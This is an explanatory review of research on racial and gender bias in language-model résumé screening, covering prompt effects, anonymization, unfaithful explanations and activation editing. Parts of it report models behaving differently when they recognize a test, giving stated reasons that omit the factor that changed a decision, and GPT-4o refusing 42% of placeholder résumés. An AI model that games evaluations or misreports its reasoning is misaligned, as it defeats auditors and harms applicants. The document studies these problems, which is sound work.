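When the prompt included Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to more than 11, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 7 to 9 points. When those models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared for Gemini and shrank for the other two. The gap grew again when the prompt asked for only the top 10%. The Claude row combines results from two models. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the direct answers, but it rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% instruction, so Karvonen and Marks used the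 older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the reasoning runs.

Gender gaps were generally smaller and favored women. Even with the simple prompt, GPT-4o favored women by nearly 4 points, so the instructions had not removed all bias.

Some of these gaps are large enough to breach the four-fifths rule. With Meta's details and the legal reminder, Mistral Small accepted 30% of white candidates and 44% of Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.67 for white candidates. With the top-10% instruction and a prompt to check for hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 6% of white candidates and 13% of Black candidates. That gap is only about 6 points, but the impact ratio is 0.50.

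No instruction worked best for every model. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap was 4 points under Tamkin and colleagues' wording and 13 to 15 points under the other three instructions. For Gemini, the same wording left a gap of 11 points, twice the gap under the hidden-assumptions instruction. Karvonen and Marks's error bars also somewhat understate the uncertainty in the averages, because they treat the four instructions as independent experiments although all four use the same résumés.

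### Fewer acceptances, larger gaps

The acceptance rates in Karvonen and Marks's tables explain much of the pattern, which they call unpredictable. A yes-or-no test leaves little room for a gap when the model accepts nearly everyone. Every gap above 4 points in the table occurred in a set-up where the model accepted fewer than 70% of candidates. Having the commercial models reason first was associated with acceptance rates of 80% or more and smaller gaps.

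Results with a different employer mostly fit this explanation. With General Motors' details and the top-10% instruction, Gemma-2 accepted fewer candidates than with Meta's details (62% instead of 80%), and its gap grew from 2 points to 5. Mistral Small accepted more (65% instead of 40%), and its gap halved to 6 points. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' audit of 14 models, the largest gap came from Claude 3 Haiku, which selected only a quarter of candidates.

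If this explanation is right, the simple prompt was too easy a screen to reveal much bias, so it didn't show that the models were fair. But acceptance rates can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 79% of candidates in one simple set-up and 82% in one with Meta's details, yet the gap was 0.5 points in the first and 7.5 points in the second.

A company that interviews 10 of 200 applicants is using a very strict cut-off, so a bias test in which most candidates pass is a poor guide to how its applicants will fare.

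### Does the employer's own text cause the gap?

Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, location and culture text together, so their main results don't show which of these mattered. Meta's careers page said the company needed "as many different voices as we can get", and this language about diversity might have encouraged a model to favor underrepresented groups. To test this, Karvonen and Marks deleted the page's section on accessibility and engagement and retested the three commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same size.

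This makes the deleted section an unlikely main cause, but it doesn't rule out similar language in the remaining text, which still listed "Give people a voice" and "Serve everyone" among Meta's principles. The text for Palantir, which was also tested, mentioned a "wide range of backgrounds", and General Motors' text included "Be Inclusive".

In other settings, the wording of a job advertisement has greatly changed the race gap. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small models rate candidates from 1 to 10 against two versions of the same advertisements. With advertisements that stressed equal opportunity, white candidates averaged 7.2 and the other groups 8.3 to 8.5. With advertisements that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style, every group's scores fell, but white candidates' fell least, to an average of 6.2, compared with 6.3 for Black candidates and 6.7 for Asian American candidates.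 So the exclusionary wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given non-white candidates.

The two results may not conflict. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's race outright and used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They asked the models how well the job suited each candidate, not whether to interview them. Their advertisements also differed from each other much more than the two versions of Meta's text, one with a particular section and one without it.

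Adding context doesn't always change the outcome. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes hiring experiments in which models showed gaps of a few percentage points. Those gaps persisted when researchers changed the hiring district from a diverse one to a predominantly white one, reworded the instructions, or removed interview transcripts and left only the résumés.

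### Have researchers repeated the experiment on newer models?

A fair result holds only in part when the test becomes more realistic. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction against bias works in a Japanese setting. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, paired each with 12 male and 12 female names, and asked five models to score the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs at fictional Japanese companies. Women's names raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points. When the prompt told the models to disregard name and gender completely, the gap was 0.14 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

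Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the five models, showed the second-strongest preference for women, after GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 showed no significant preference at first but a small one after the instruction. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might have worked better. Their experiment supports Karvonen and Marks's finding that instructions are unreliable. But every version included the employer's details, so the experiment doesn't test whether realistic details create bias.

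Every model that Karvonen and Marks tested now has a successor. Gao and colleagues' audit includes models from 2026, and its prompts named the employer and location. Most of its gaps were under 3 points. But its prompts had no text about company culture and no instruction to be selective, and many of Karvonen and Marks's largest gaps appeared with one or both. It is therefore unclear whether current models would show gaps of 7 to 12 points under those conditions.

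The test also simplified real hiring. It used résumés from only one field, compared only Black with white candidates and male with female candidates, and usually left out the detailed job description that a real screening tool would have.

### Colleges as proxies

An employer can respond to these results by deleting names before the model reads the résumé. To test whether this was enough, Karvonen and Marks removed names and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Howard University and Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, indicated a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory indicated a white one. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, so location alone can't explain a difference.

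When the prompt included Meta's details, all four open models favored the candidates from historically Black colleges. The gap was nearly 8 points for both Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B, and 2 to 3 points for the other two. For Mistral Small, one line about an alumni group had about two-thirds as much effect as a name and pronouns.

A college also signals prestige and academic focus, so a gap between Howard and Georgetown may not be due to race. Karvonen and Marks's best evidence that race was involved is that an internal correction for race reduced the gap to about 2 points or less. They had built the correction from other text, without using these colleges.

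Keita and colleagues cite 2016 research in which some minority applicants tried to avoid discrimination by leaving out or disguising memberships that would reveal their race, such as membership in an association of Black engineers.

### What an anonymized résumé still reveals

The largest test of this problem comes from Singapore. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) collected 100 real job descriptions and had a language model write a résumé without a name for each. They then made 40 variants of each résumé by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, while keeping the qualifications the same. Five variants represented each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. They gave the 100 originals and 4,000 variants to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

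The researchers first checked whether models could infer the candidate's group. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The models scored at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. Thirty-two working professionals in Singapore did about as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

Tan and colleagues then removed the details step by step to find out which ones revealed a candidate's ethnicity or gender. For Gemini 3 Flash, languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. "English, Tamil" and "English, Malay" are strong clues in Singapore, and the model's score dropped from about 0.97 to 0.13 when languages were removed. To identify gender, the model needed several weaker clues together. Its score rose from 0.47 with languages only to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 when volunteering was also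 added and 0.98 with hobbies as well.

Baking, Girl Guides and volunteering at a day-care center for the elderly together strongly suggest that a candidate is a woman, though baking alone is not a reliable sign. An employer that looked at each detail separately might therefore see no reason to delete any of them.

### Comparing two résumés or scoring them one by one

Tan and colleagues used these résumés in two tests. In the direct comparison, the model compared a résumé that had the extra section with the original, and chose the better candidate or declared a tie. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and counted a tie as half a win, so résumés with the extra section would have a win rate of 50% if the model ignored that section. In the score-and-shortlist test, the model scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group got the top score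 for the job. All 41 résumés for a job had the same qualifications, so they should all have tied for first.

Résumés with the extra section won about 60% of direct comparisons, whichever group they represented. In the scoring test, the average group reached the top score only about 30% of the time. The gap between the best- and worst-performing groups was about 6 percentage points in both tests, but that is a larger relative disadvantage when only 30% succeed. An employer that interviews only the top scorers would also reject a candidate who scored just one point lower.

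The models mostly agreed on the order of the groups. Résumés for Chinese men ranked highest on average in both the scoring test and the direct comparisons. Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally did better than Malay and Indian candidates, and Malay women came last in the scoring test. Gender results depended on the test. When the models scored résumés separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. In direct comparisons, men did better than women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but worse among Malay and Indian candidates.

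These results differ in direction from those of Karvonen and Marks, who found an advantage for women and a minority group. The studies differ in country, groups, models and signals, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. An employer also can't assume that a model that favors women's names in one test will favor women when it sees only their hobbies.

### Is the model reacting to ethnicity or to skills?

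The main objection to the Singapore study is that hobbies and activities can be evidence of ability. The Chinese male résumés included a robotics club and building computers, while one of the Malay female résumés listed caring for younger siblings. A model might rank a résumé with robotics higher for an engineering job without inferring ethnicity. The results give this objection some support. Of the 18 models, 15 ranked Chinese men first in jobs where neither sex predominates, but only four did in jobs held mostly by women.

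Tan and colleagues reduced the problem with another comparison, which excluded job descriptions that asked for a particular language and used résumés that differed only in the languages listed. They tested four smaller models, all of which gave the highest win rate to the Chinese-associated version, which added Mandarin. The difference between the best and worst languages ranged from under 1 point for Mistral Small to 13 points for GPT-5-mini. Robotics can't explain these results, but Mandarin may be useful with customers or colleagues in Singapore even when the advertisement doesn't mention it, so the test still can't fully separate a preference for Chinese candidates from a preference for Mandarin speakers.

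The study is also a stress test that concentrates deliberately stereotyped details in one section of the résumé. Many real résumés contain fewer clues or contradictory ones. The study's percentages therefore measure how strongly models can react to such details, not how much discrimination occurs in Singapore, as Tan and colleagues also point out.

Asking the models to justify their decisions did not reliably reduce the gap between groups. The average gap rose slightly in both tests, but it shrank for some models and grew for others, with no significant trend. The smaller gaps that Karvonen and Marks saw when models reasoned first may therefore be specific to their set-up.

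### What removing names can and can't do

Deleting names works if the name is the only clue to gender. Hoffstedde and colleagues used an automatic filter to replace every name with a placeholder, which removed nearly all of the gender gap. This was almost guaranteed, because the male and female versions were then identical. A real résumé would still contain other clues.

The filter also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés with placeholders, apparently because the placeholder conflicted with its safety rules. An employer that anonymized résumés this way could lose a large share of its evaluations unless it noticed the refusals.

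An employer could also delete hobbies and volunteering, usually without losing much useful information. Languages are harder to remove because some jobs require them. Colleges and past employers are harder still because they are part of the qualifications the tool is supposed to assess. Anonymization can therefore reduce the group information in a résumé, but removing all of it would also remove some of the evidence that a candidate can do the job.

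### Do models recognize a bias test?

Models may also look fair in simple tests because the prompts resemble published bias tests, many of which use a short prompt with a résumé, a stereotypical name and a warning about discrimination. A model could have learned from such material to give even-handed answers to similar prompts without being equally even-handed in ordinary use. If so, adding an employer's details might expose bias by making the prompt look less like a test.

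No direct evidence from hiring appears to settle this question. Karvonen and Marks raise the issue only in an appendix, where they note that when a model knows it is being evaluated, it is hard to tell from its answers alone whether it is really fair or just complying. They did not measure whether their models recognized the test.

Research on other tasks shows that AI models can recognize when they are being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a study by the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were good at telling tests from real conversations.

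*Value Leakage* (2026) provides the closest thing to causal evidence. It measured whether models' apparent values skewed their answers in a task called Donation Bet. Adding a sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested, but a model may take such a sentence as a request to be careful. Without the sentence, most models showed little clear sign of noticing the test, although the researchers could see only summaries of some commercial models' reasoning.

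Familiar wording may also affect results even if a model never identifies the prompt as a test. *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not* (2025) rewrote questions from a well-known bias benchmark to imply a person's identity instead of stating it. When the text didn't give enough information to answer a question about race or ethnicity, GPT-4o correctly identified the question as unanswerable 95% of the time with the original wording and 84% with the new wording. The rewording made almost no difference for questions about religion.

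Other evidence counts against the idea that models show less bias when they detect a test. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing two models' internal signal of being tested did not increase the measured bias. Karvonen and Marks's results also count somewhat against the idea, because the gaps appeared even though their realistic prompts still contained warnings against discrimination, perhaps the most obvious sign of a bias test.

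A fairly simple, direct experiment would be to state in half of the realistic prompts that the prompt is a bias test, then see whether the gaps shrink. Researchers would also need to hold the acceptance rate steady, because a model that accepted more candidates when told about the test would show a smaller gap for that reason alone.

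## Why can a model's answers and stated reasons hide bias?

A language model's explanation of a decision is generated text, not a record of the calculations that produced the decision. The explanation can list real qualifications and still omit the detail that changed the outcome. Equal selection rates can also hide bias, because the numbers inside a model that track a candidate's competence may differ between groups without changing any answers in a particular test.

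### Sixty-three changed decisions

Karvonen and Marks found large gaps after adding an employer's details to their prompts, then checked whether someone reading the models' stated reasoning could have spotted the bias. They searched the explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o for keywords and also had GPT-4o review them. Neither check found an explanation that mentioned race or gender.

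Those explanations were only a sentence or two long, so Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length before answering. In the scenario they chose, it offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than to white and male candidates. Changing the name and pronouns changed its decision on 63 résumés. None of its explanations for those decisions acknowledged race or gender.

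One of the résumés belonged to an IT specialist with a military background, an electrical engineering degree and about 20 years of experience. The model accepted it under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. Both explanations cited the experience as a strength and gave the same two concerns, the government background and the résumé's format. The explanation for Williams described the core skills as "transferable", while the one for Baker concluded that the same background "might not put him in the top tier". Either explanation looks reasonable alone, and a recruiter would normally see only one.

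A model's answers vary from run to run, so its decisions on some of the 63 résumés might have changed even under the same name. But random variation would not favor one group by 10 points, so at least some of the explanations must have been incomplete.

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, offers stronger evidence because the researchers knew the real reason for the model's decisions. They trained a small model to make loan decisions by simple rules, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by the chosen attribute but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. The problem also occurs without such artificial rules. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found reasoning that did not match the model's actual basis for answering on 16.3% of ordinary question pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3%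 for DeepSeek R1.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that explanations are more trustworthy when a model needs the written steps to reach an answer, as in a hard math problem. A model can screen a résumé without written steps, and most résumés contain enough strengths and weaknesses to justify either decision.

### Searching for factors the model doesn't mention

A keyword search can find a factor only if the researcher already suspects it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search so that it can find factors nobody had thought to check. The method needs only a model's answers and explanations, not access to its internal workings.

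The search begins with 30 résumés, three from each of ten groups of similar résumés. A language model reads them and proposes details that might sway a biased evaluator, from gender to the style of an email address. It doesn't see any answers from the model under test. For hiring, this step produced 260 possible factors.

For each factor, another model writes two versions of a résumé, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model then judges whether anything else changed that could affect the decision. This check removed 167 of the hiring factors, and Arcuschin and colleagues also dropped three duplicates, which left 90. One of the rejected tests was meant to vary the prestige of a candidate's school, but it replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college, so the level of education changed too.

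Strict checking makes the results easier to interpret but limits what the search can find. Tests of names and pronouns pass easily because they change only a few words. A proposed test of age failed because the "older" résumés also had much more experience. The method is therefore better at detecting reactions to names than to career history.

Next, the model under test explains its decisions on unaltered résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues discard any factor it cites as a reason in more than 30% of those explanations, since that factor isn't hidden. The model then judges both versions of each résumé, starting with 200 pairs and roughly doubling the sample each round. McNemar's test shows whether the changed decisions favor one version over the other. With dozens of factors, the usual 5% significance level would produce false alarms, so the researchers divide it by the number of factors they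 test. GPT-4.1 had 76 factors left, so each had to meet a level of 0.05/76, or about 0.07%.

In each round, a language model also reads the explanations for pairs where the decision changed. If they cite the factor in more than 30% of cases, the researchers discard it. The remaining factors are unverbalized biases, meaning that they shift the tested model's decisions but its stated reasoning mostly doesn't cite them.

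### The formal definition

Let $x$ be an application and $c$ a factor, such as Spanish ability. Write $x_c^+$ for the version with the factor and $x_c^-$ for the version without it, and let $M$ be 1 if the model offers an interview and 0 if it doesn't. The pairs with changed decisions form two sets:

$$D^+ = \{x : M(x_c^+)=1,\ M(x_c^-)=0\} \qquad D^- = \{x : M(x_c^+)=0,\ M(x_c^-)=1\}$$

The factor is an unverbalized bias if the two sets differ significantly in size and if

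$$\frac{\text{number of changed pairs whose explanations cite } c}{|D^+| + |D^-|} \le 0.3$$

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs. In 60 it accepts only the version with Spanish, and in 20 only the version without. The effect size is (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is (40 − 1)²/80, or about 19, well above the 11.6 needed at GPT-4.1's strict level. If the explanations cite Spanish in only 10 of the 80 pairs where the decision changed, or 12.5%, Spanish ability counts as an unverbalized bias.

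An "unverbalized" factor is therefore one that the model seldom cites but may still cite occasionally. The exact threshold matters less than it might seem, because most factors were far from it. Across the hiring, loan and university admissions tasks that Arcuschin and colleagues studied, only about 8% of the citation rates for changed decisions fell between 20% and 40%.

### What the search found in hiring

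Seven models, all from 2025, judged up to 1,336 résumés for the same technical job at Meta. The table shows their unverbalized gender and race biases in percentage points. A range means that several versions of the test, such as changing pronouns or first names, each showed an effect.

| Model | Advantage for women | Advantage for Black candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
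| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

QwQ-32B also favored candidates who listed Spanish ability, by 4.0 points, although the job description didn't ask for it.

A dash can mean either that the model showed no significant effect or that it cited the factor too often for the bias to count as hidden, so a model with a dash may still be biased. Grok is the clearest example of the second case. In the admissions task, it discussed whether the applicant belonged to a racial minority in 67.5% of its ordinary explanations, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes described diversity as a point in the applicant's favor. An auditor who counted only unverbalized biases would rate Grok well because it stated its preferences openly.

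Some of the largest effects also appeared in the models' stated reasons. In one test, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and location was mentioned in the explanation every time the decision changed.

The hidden effects are smaller than the 6- to 12-point gaps that Karvonen and Marks found when models answered without reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because their strict tests miss weaker effects. That is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but some of the sizes they report are probably too high. At typical sample sizes, their method reliably detects only effects of about 4 to 5 points, so a smaller effect passes the tests mainly when chance makes it look larger.

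About a third of the published confidence intervals across the three tasks include zero, such as the interval of −0.3 to 6.2 points for one of GPT-4.1's gender effects. This seems to contradict the strict significance test, probably because the intervals treat the two versions of a résumé as separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide.

### One fact, two interpretations

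Models often cite the same facts in their explanations for both versions of an application but interpret them differently. In one loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed an application from a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was inconsistent with his job and raised the possibility of fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Neither explanation gave ethnicity as a reason.

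This makes hidden bias hard for a reviewer to catch. The suspicion about the janitor's income is sensible, and a careful loan officer might share it. A reviewer could see the problem only by comparing this version with the other one, which doesn't exist for a real applicant.

Training a model to reason at length didn't eliminate unverbalized bias in the one comparison that Arcuschin and colleagues made. They tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, against a conventional model built from the same base. On loan decisions, each model had three unverbalized biases, though not the same three.

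### When is an unmentioned factor a bias?

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. Speaking Spanish is a skill that an employer with Spanish-speaking customers or colleagues might reasonably value. In the published example, the version with Spanish also mentioned experience translating documents. QwQ-32B cited "bilingualism" in its explanation for accepting that version, which was one of the minority of cases where the model disclosed the factor.

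To check whether models rewarded language skills in general, Arcuschin and colleagues tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs for each combination. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2.0 points, and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. The pattern suggests models may react to an ethnic association with Spanish as well as to the skill. The evidence is weak because none of the effects passed the full correction for multiple tests. Spanish may also be more useful than German at a US company.

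The method can show that a factor matters and is missing from the model's explanations, but someone who knows the job still has to decide whether the factor is legitimate. That decision is easy for gender and race but not for Spanish ability or formal writing.

### How well does the search work?

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B. They took 20 factors from the loan task and told the model to favor a factor either secretly or openly. The method found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly discarded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the model that reads explanations wrongly marked them as citing the factor. The planted biases were deliberately strong, so the detection rate for natural ones is probably lower.

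Even people find it hard to tell whether an explanation cites a factor as a reason or only mentions it. "She graduated from Howard" could be either. The model that made this judgment agreed with the consensus of two human readers on 84 of 100 examples. It tended to treat passing mentions as reasons, which makes the search more likely to miss a hidden bias than to report one that isn't there. It can also miss cases where an explanation cites a proxy for gender, such as a women's sports team, instead of gender itself.

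### How a model represents race and gender

Researchers can look for bias inside a model as well as in its explanations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers called an activation. The list can have thousands of entries, which work like coordinates for a point in space. If a model distinguishes Black-associated from white-associated names, the points for the two sets of names will tend to lie in different places. Subtracting the average of one set of points from the average of the other gives a direction that represents the racial contrast.

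*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes another way to find such directions. The gender directions it finds correlate more closely with bias in a model's answers than those found by taking the difference between averages.

Finding a direction shows that the model distinguishes the groups, but not that the distinction affects its decisions. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested for that effect in two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They gave the models invented profiles for college admissions and jobs, with race signaled only by the name. They then searched for the part of the activation that represented race and swapped only that part between applicants. In 74% to 85% of tests, the model's decision matched the one it made when they changed the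 name in the prompt instead.

The representation doesn't determine which applicants a model favors. Gemma 2B favored white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, unlike the larger models in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested Olmo-3-32B before and after post-training. They changed one label in a résumé, such as "male" to "female", and measured how far the activation at each layer moved toward choosing that candidate. Post-training made almost no difference in the early layers. By the last layer, it had shifted the effect of the "female" label by 0.27 and that of the "Black" label by 0.44 in the candidate's favor, on the model's internal scale. The effect of the disability label shifted slightly against the candidate.

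This suggests that post-training changed how later layers use demographic information, at least in this model. But the résumés stated gender, race and disability outright, so the effect of a name might build up differently.

### Equal hiring rates, different internal scores

A model can also represent groups differently without hiring them at different rates. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents expertise. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences typical of a beginner. They then used the position of any other activation along this direction as an expertise score.

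Fuentes and Mueller tested whether the direction affected hiring by pushing three small models' activations along it while the models judged 111 IT résumés. Gemma-2-2B normally hired 49.6% of the candidates, but 74.6% when they pushed toward expertise and 24.8% when they pushed away from it. Pushing away from expertise also reduced hiring in the other two models.

The internal scores differed by race and gender even though the résumés differed only in their names, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. These models would therefore have passed an ordinary paired test, though a test with only 111 résumés could have missed a gap of a few points.

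The direction may not always represent competence. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. Also, an internal difference doesn't harm applicants unless it changes a decision.

Race- and gender-related signals inside a model might change its decisions under other conditions, such as a stricter cut-off. That would help explain why fair results in simple prompts didn't last when the prompts became more realistic. Karvonen and Marks looked for this link by counting these signals in models that seemed fair in simple tests. Models with more of them tended to show more bias later. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they could not reliably predict which instructions against bias would fail.

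### Neutralizing a direction

If a direction in a model's activations carries the influence of race, editing the activations along that direction should remove the influence without any instruction to the model. Karvonen and Marks did this with affine concept editing, which moves every activation to the midpoint between two groups along one direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

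They began with short invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' 2023 study, not with résumés. For each layer, they averaged the activations for white-associated and Black-associated versions and subtracted one average from the other. They rescaled the result so that entries with unusually large variation would not dominate it, then gave it a length of 1. Call this direction $u$, and call the two group averages $r_+$ and $r_-$. The neutral point $b$ is halfway between the groups:

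$$b = \frac{\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle}{2}$$

The angle brackets mean a dot product, which here measures how far a point lies along $u$. The edit to an activation $v$ is

$$v' = v - \left(\langle v, u\rangle - b\right)u$$

In a simple example, each activation has two numbers, the first representing race and the second work experience. The direction for race is $u = (1, 0)$. If the group averages along this direction are 3 and −1, the neutral point is $b = 1$.

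A candidate with the activation $v = (3, 1)$ has a position of 3 along $u$. This is 2 above the neutral point, so the edit subtracts 2 × (1, 0), which gives (1, 1). A candidate from the other group with the same experience has the activation (−1, 1). This is 2 below the neutral point, so the edit adds 2 × (1, 0), which also gives (1, 1). Later calculations can't distinguish the two candidates by race, but the number for experience is unchanged.

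Setting the first number to zero would also make the candidates identical, but when Karvonen and Marks tried this simpler edit, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. The midpoint is usually closer to values the model normally produces. In practice, Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together, at every layer and for every word fragment.

### What the editing changed

Editing reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. The same correction also shrank the gaps between candidates from different colleges. To measure the side effects, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also recorded the share of candidates each model accepted when the prompt included Meta's details.

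| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

The loss on MMLU ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points. It was minor for Mistral Small and Gemma-2 but noticeable for Gemma-3 12B. MMLU is also a poor measure of how well a model screens résumés, and Karvonen and Marks didn't test whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates.

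Editing also changed the models' overall acceptance rates. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Its acceptance rates for Black and white candidates had differed by about 10 points, so raising the white candidates' rate to match the Black candidates' rate would have increased overall acceptance by only about 5 points. In Mistral Small, overall acceptance fell by about 7 points, roughly what would happen if the Black candidates' rate dropped to the white candidates' rate. Editing can equalize treatment by making a tool more lenient or more strict, so an employer would need to check which had happened and reset the cut-off.

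### Who could use it, and for which groups?

Editing requires access to a model's internal calculations. An employer or vendor that runs an open model has this access, but one that sends résumés to a commercial model through the developer's service usually doesn't and would have to rely on the developer. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o but could edit only the open models.

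An edit that works for one prompt may fail for another. Nguyen and Tan reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 37% to 57% by averaging the race component across applicants. The component they found in admissions prompts also helped with hiring prompts. But the correction could fail when they reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race directly, and it transferred even less well in LLaMA. Karvonen and Marks had more success moving from invented scenarios to real résumés, perhaps because they used larger models and edited every layer. An employer would still have to repeat the bias test after changing the prompt or the model.

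The most basic limit is that Karvonen and Marks built and tested their directions on only two contrasts, Black with white and male with female. Moving everyone to the midpoint between Black and white doesn't ensure there is no gap between other groups, such as Chinese and Malay candidates, and it doesn't address age or disability. Each new contrast would need its own examples and test. They also didn't test combinations such as race and gender together, so a small average gap for each could still leave a larger one for Black women or white men.

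## How can individual decisions be unfair when group averages match?

A hiring tool can advance every group at the same rate and still change its decision about a particular applicant when only the name changes. The group averages still match if changing names helps about as many members of each group as it hurts. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, call this pattern symmetric instability. A fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone with a long career gap, can also be unfair to individuals without creating a difference between groups. People disagree about whether such treatment is discrimination or just poor quality, and part of the answer depends on how often a tool's decision changes when it assesses the same application again.

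### Nearly a million summaries

Nghiem and colleagues studied AI-written résumé summaries, which a recruiter may read instead of the résumé. They took anonymized career histories and filled in each job with four standard tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. This gave 1,073 résumés covering 232 job titles, and most résumés had five versions with different tasks. They matched each version to three real job postings and gave it eight names, one male and one female for each of four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Four older models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 9B) summarized each combination of version, posting and name twice, producing 982,656 summaries.

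Each summary had four sentences. The first three could contain only facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how the applicant's experience fit the job. The instructions prohibited names and gendered pronouns, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name, so a later reader could rarely tell which name had been on the résumé.

On average, the name made almost no difference. It changed a summary's length by less than one word and its tone by about 0.01 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The facts were mostly stable too. An automated fact-checker gave lower confidence scores to some third sentences, so the researchers reviewed 50 of these by hand. They judged 40 to be accurate paraphrases, seven to be mild exaggerations and three to be false.

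The fourth sentence varied more, mostly in a small share of extreme cases. Nghiem and colleagues scored it from 0 to 1 for "agency", meaning language that presents someone as active and decisive. For one chief executive job, Llama's sentence about the applicant included "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and scored 0.08. Under a Black man's name, it included "staff management" and scored 0.90. Many recruiters would see little difference between those phrases, so a large gap in agency scores doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

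### From wording to hiring scores

To see whether the wording mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had two models act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models read the original résumé with its name, only the fourth sentence of the summary, or the whole summary. Each format had 5,000 cases, each with eight versions from the same résumé under different names. The table shows the results for summaries written by Gemma, whose fourth sentences varied the most. The last column gives the flip rate, which is the chance that the scores for two of the eight names fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, here a score of 6.

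| Judge | What the judge read | Average gap between highest and lowest score | Cases with a gap of 2 points or more | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence only | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
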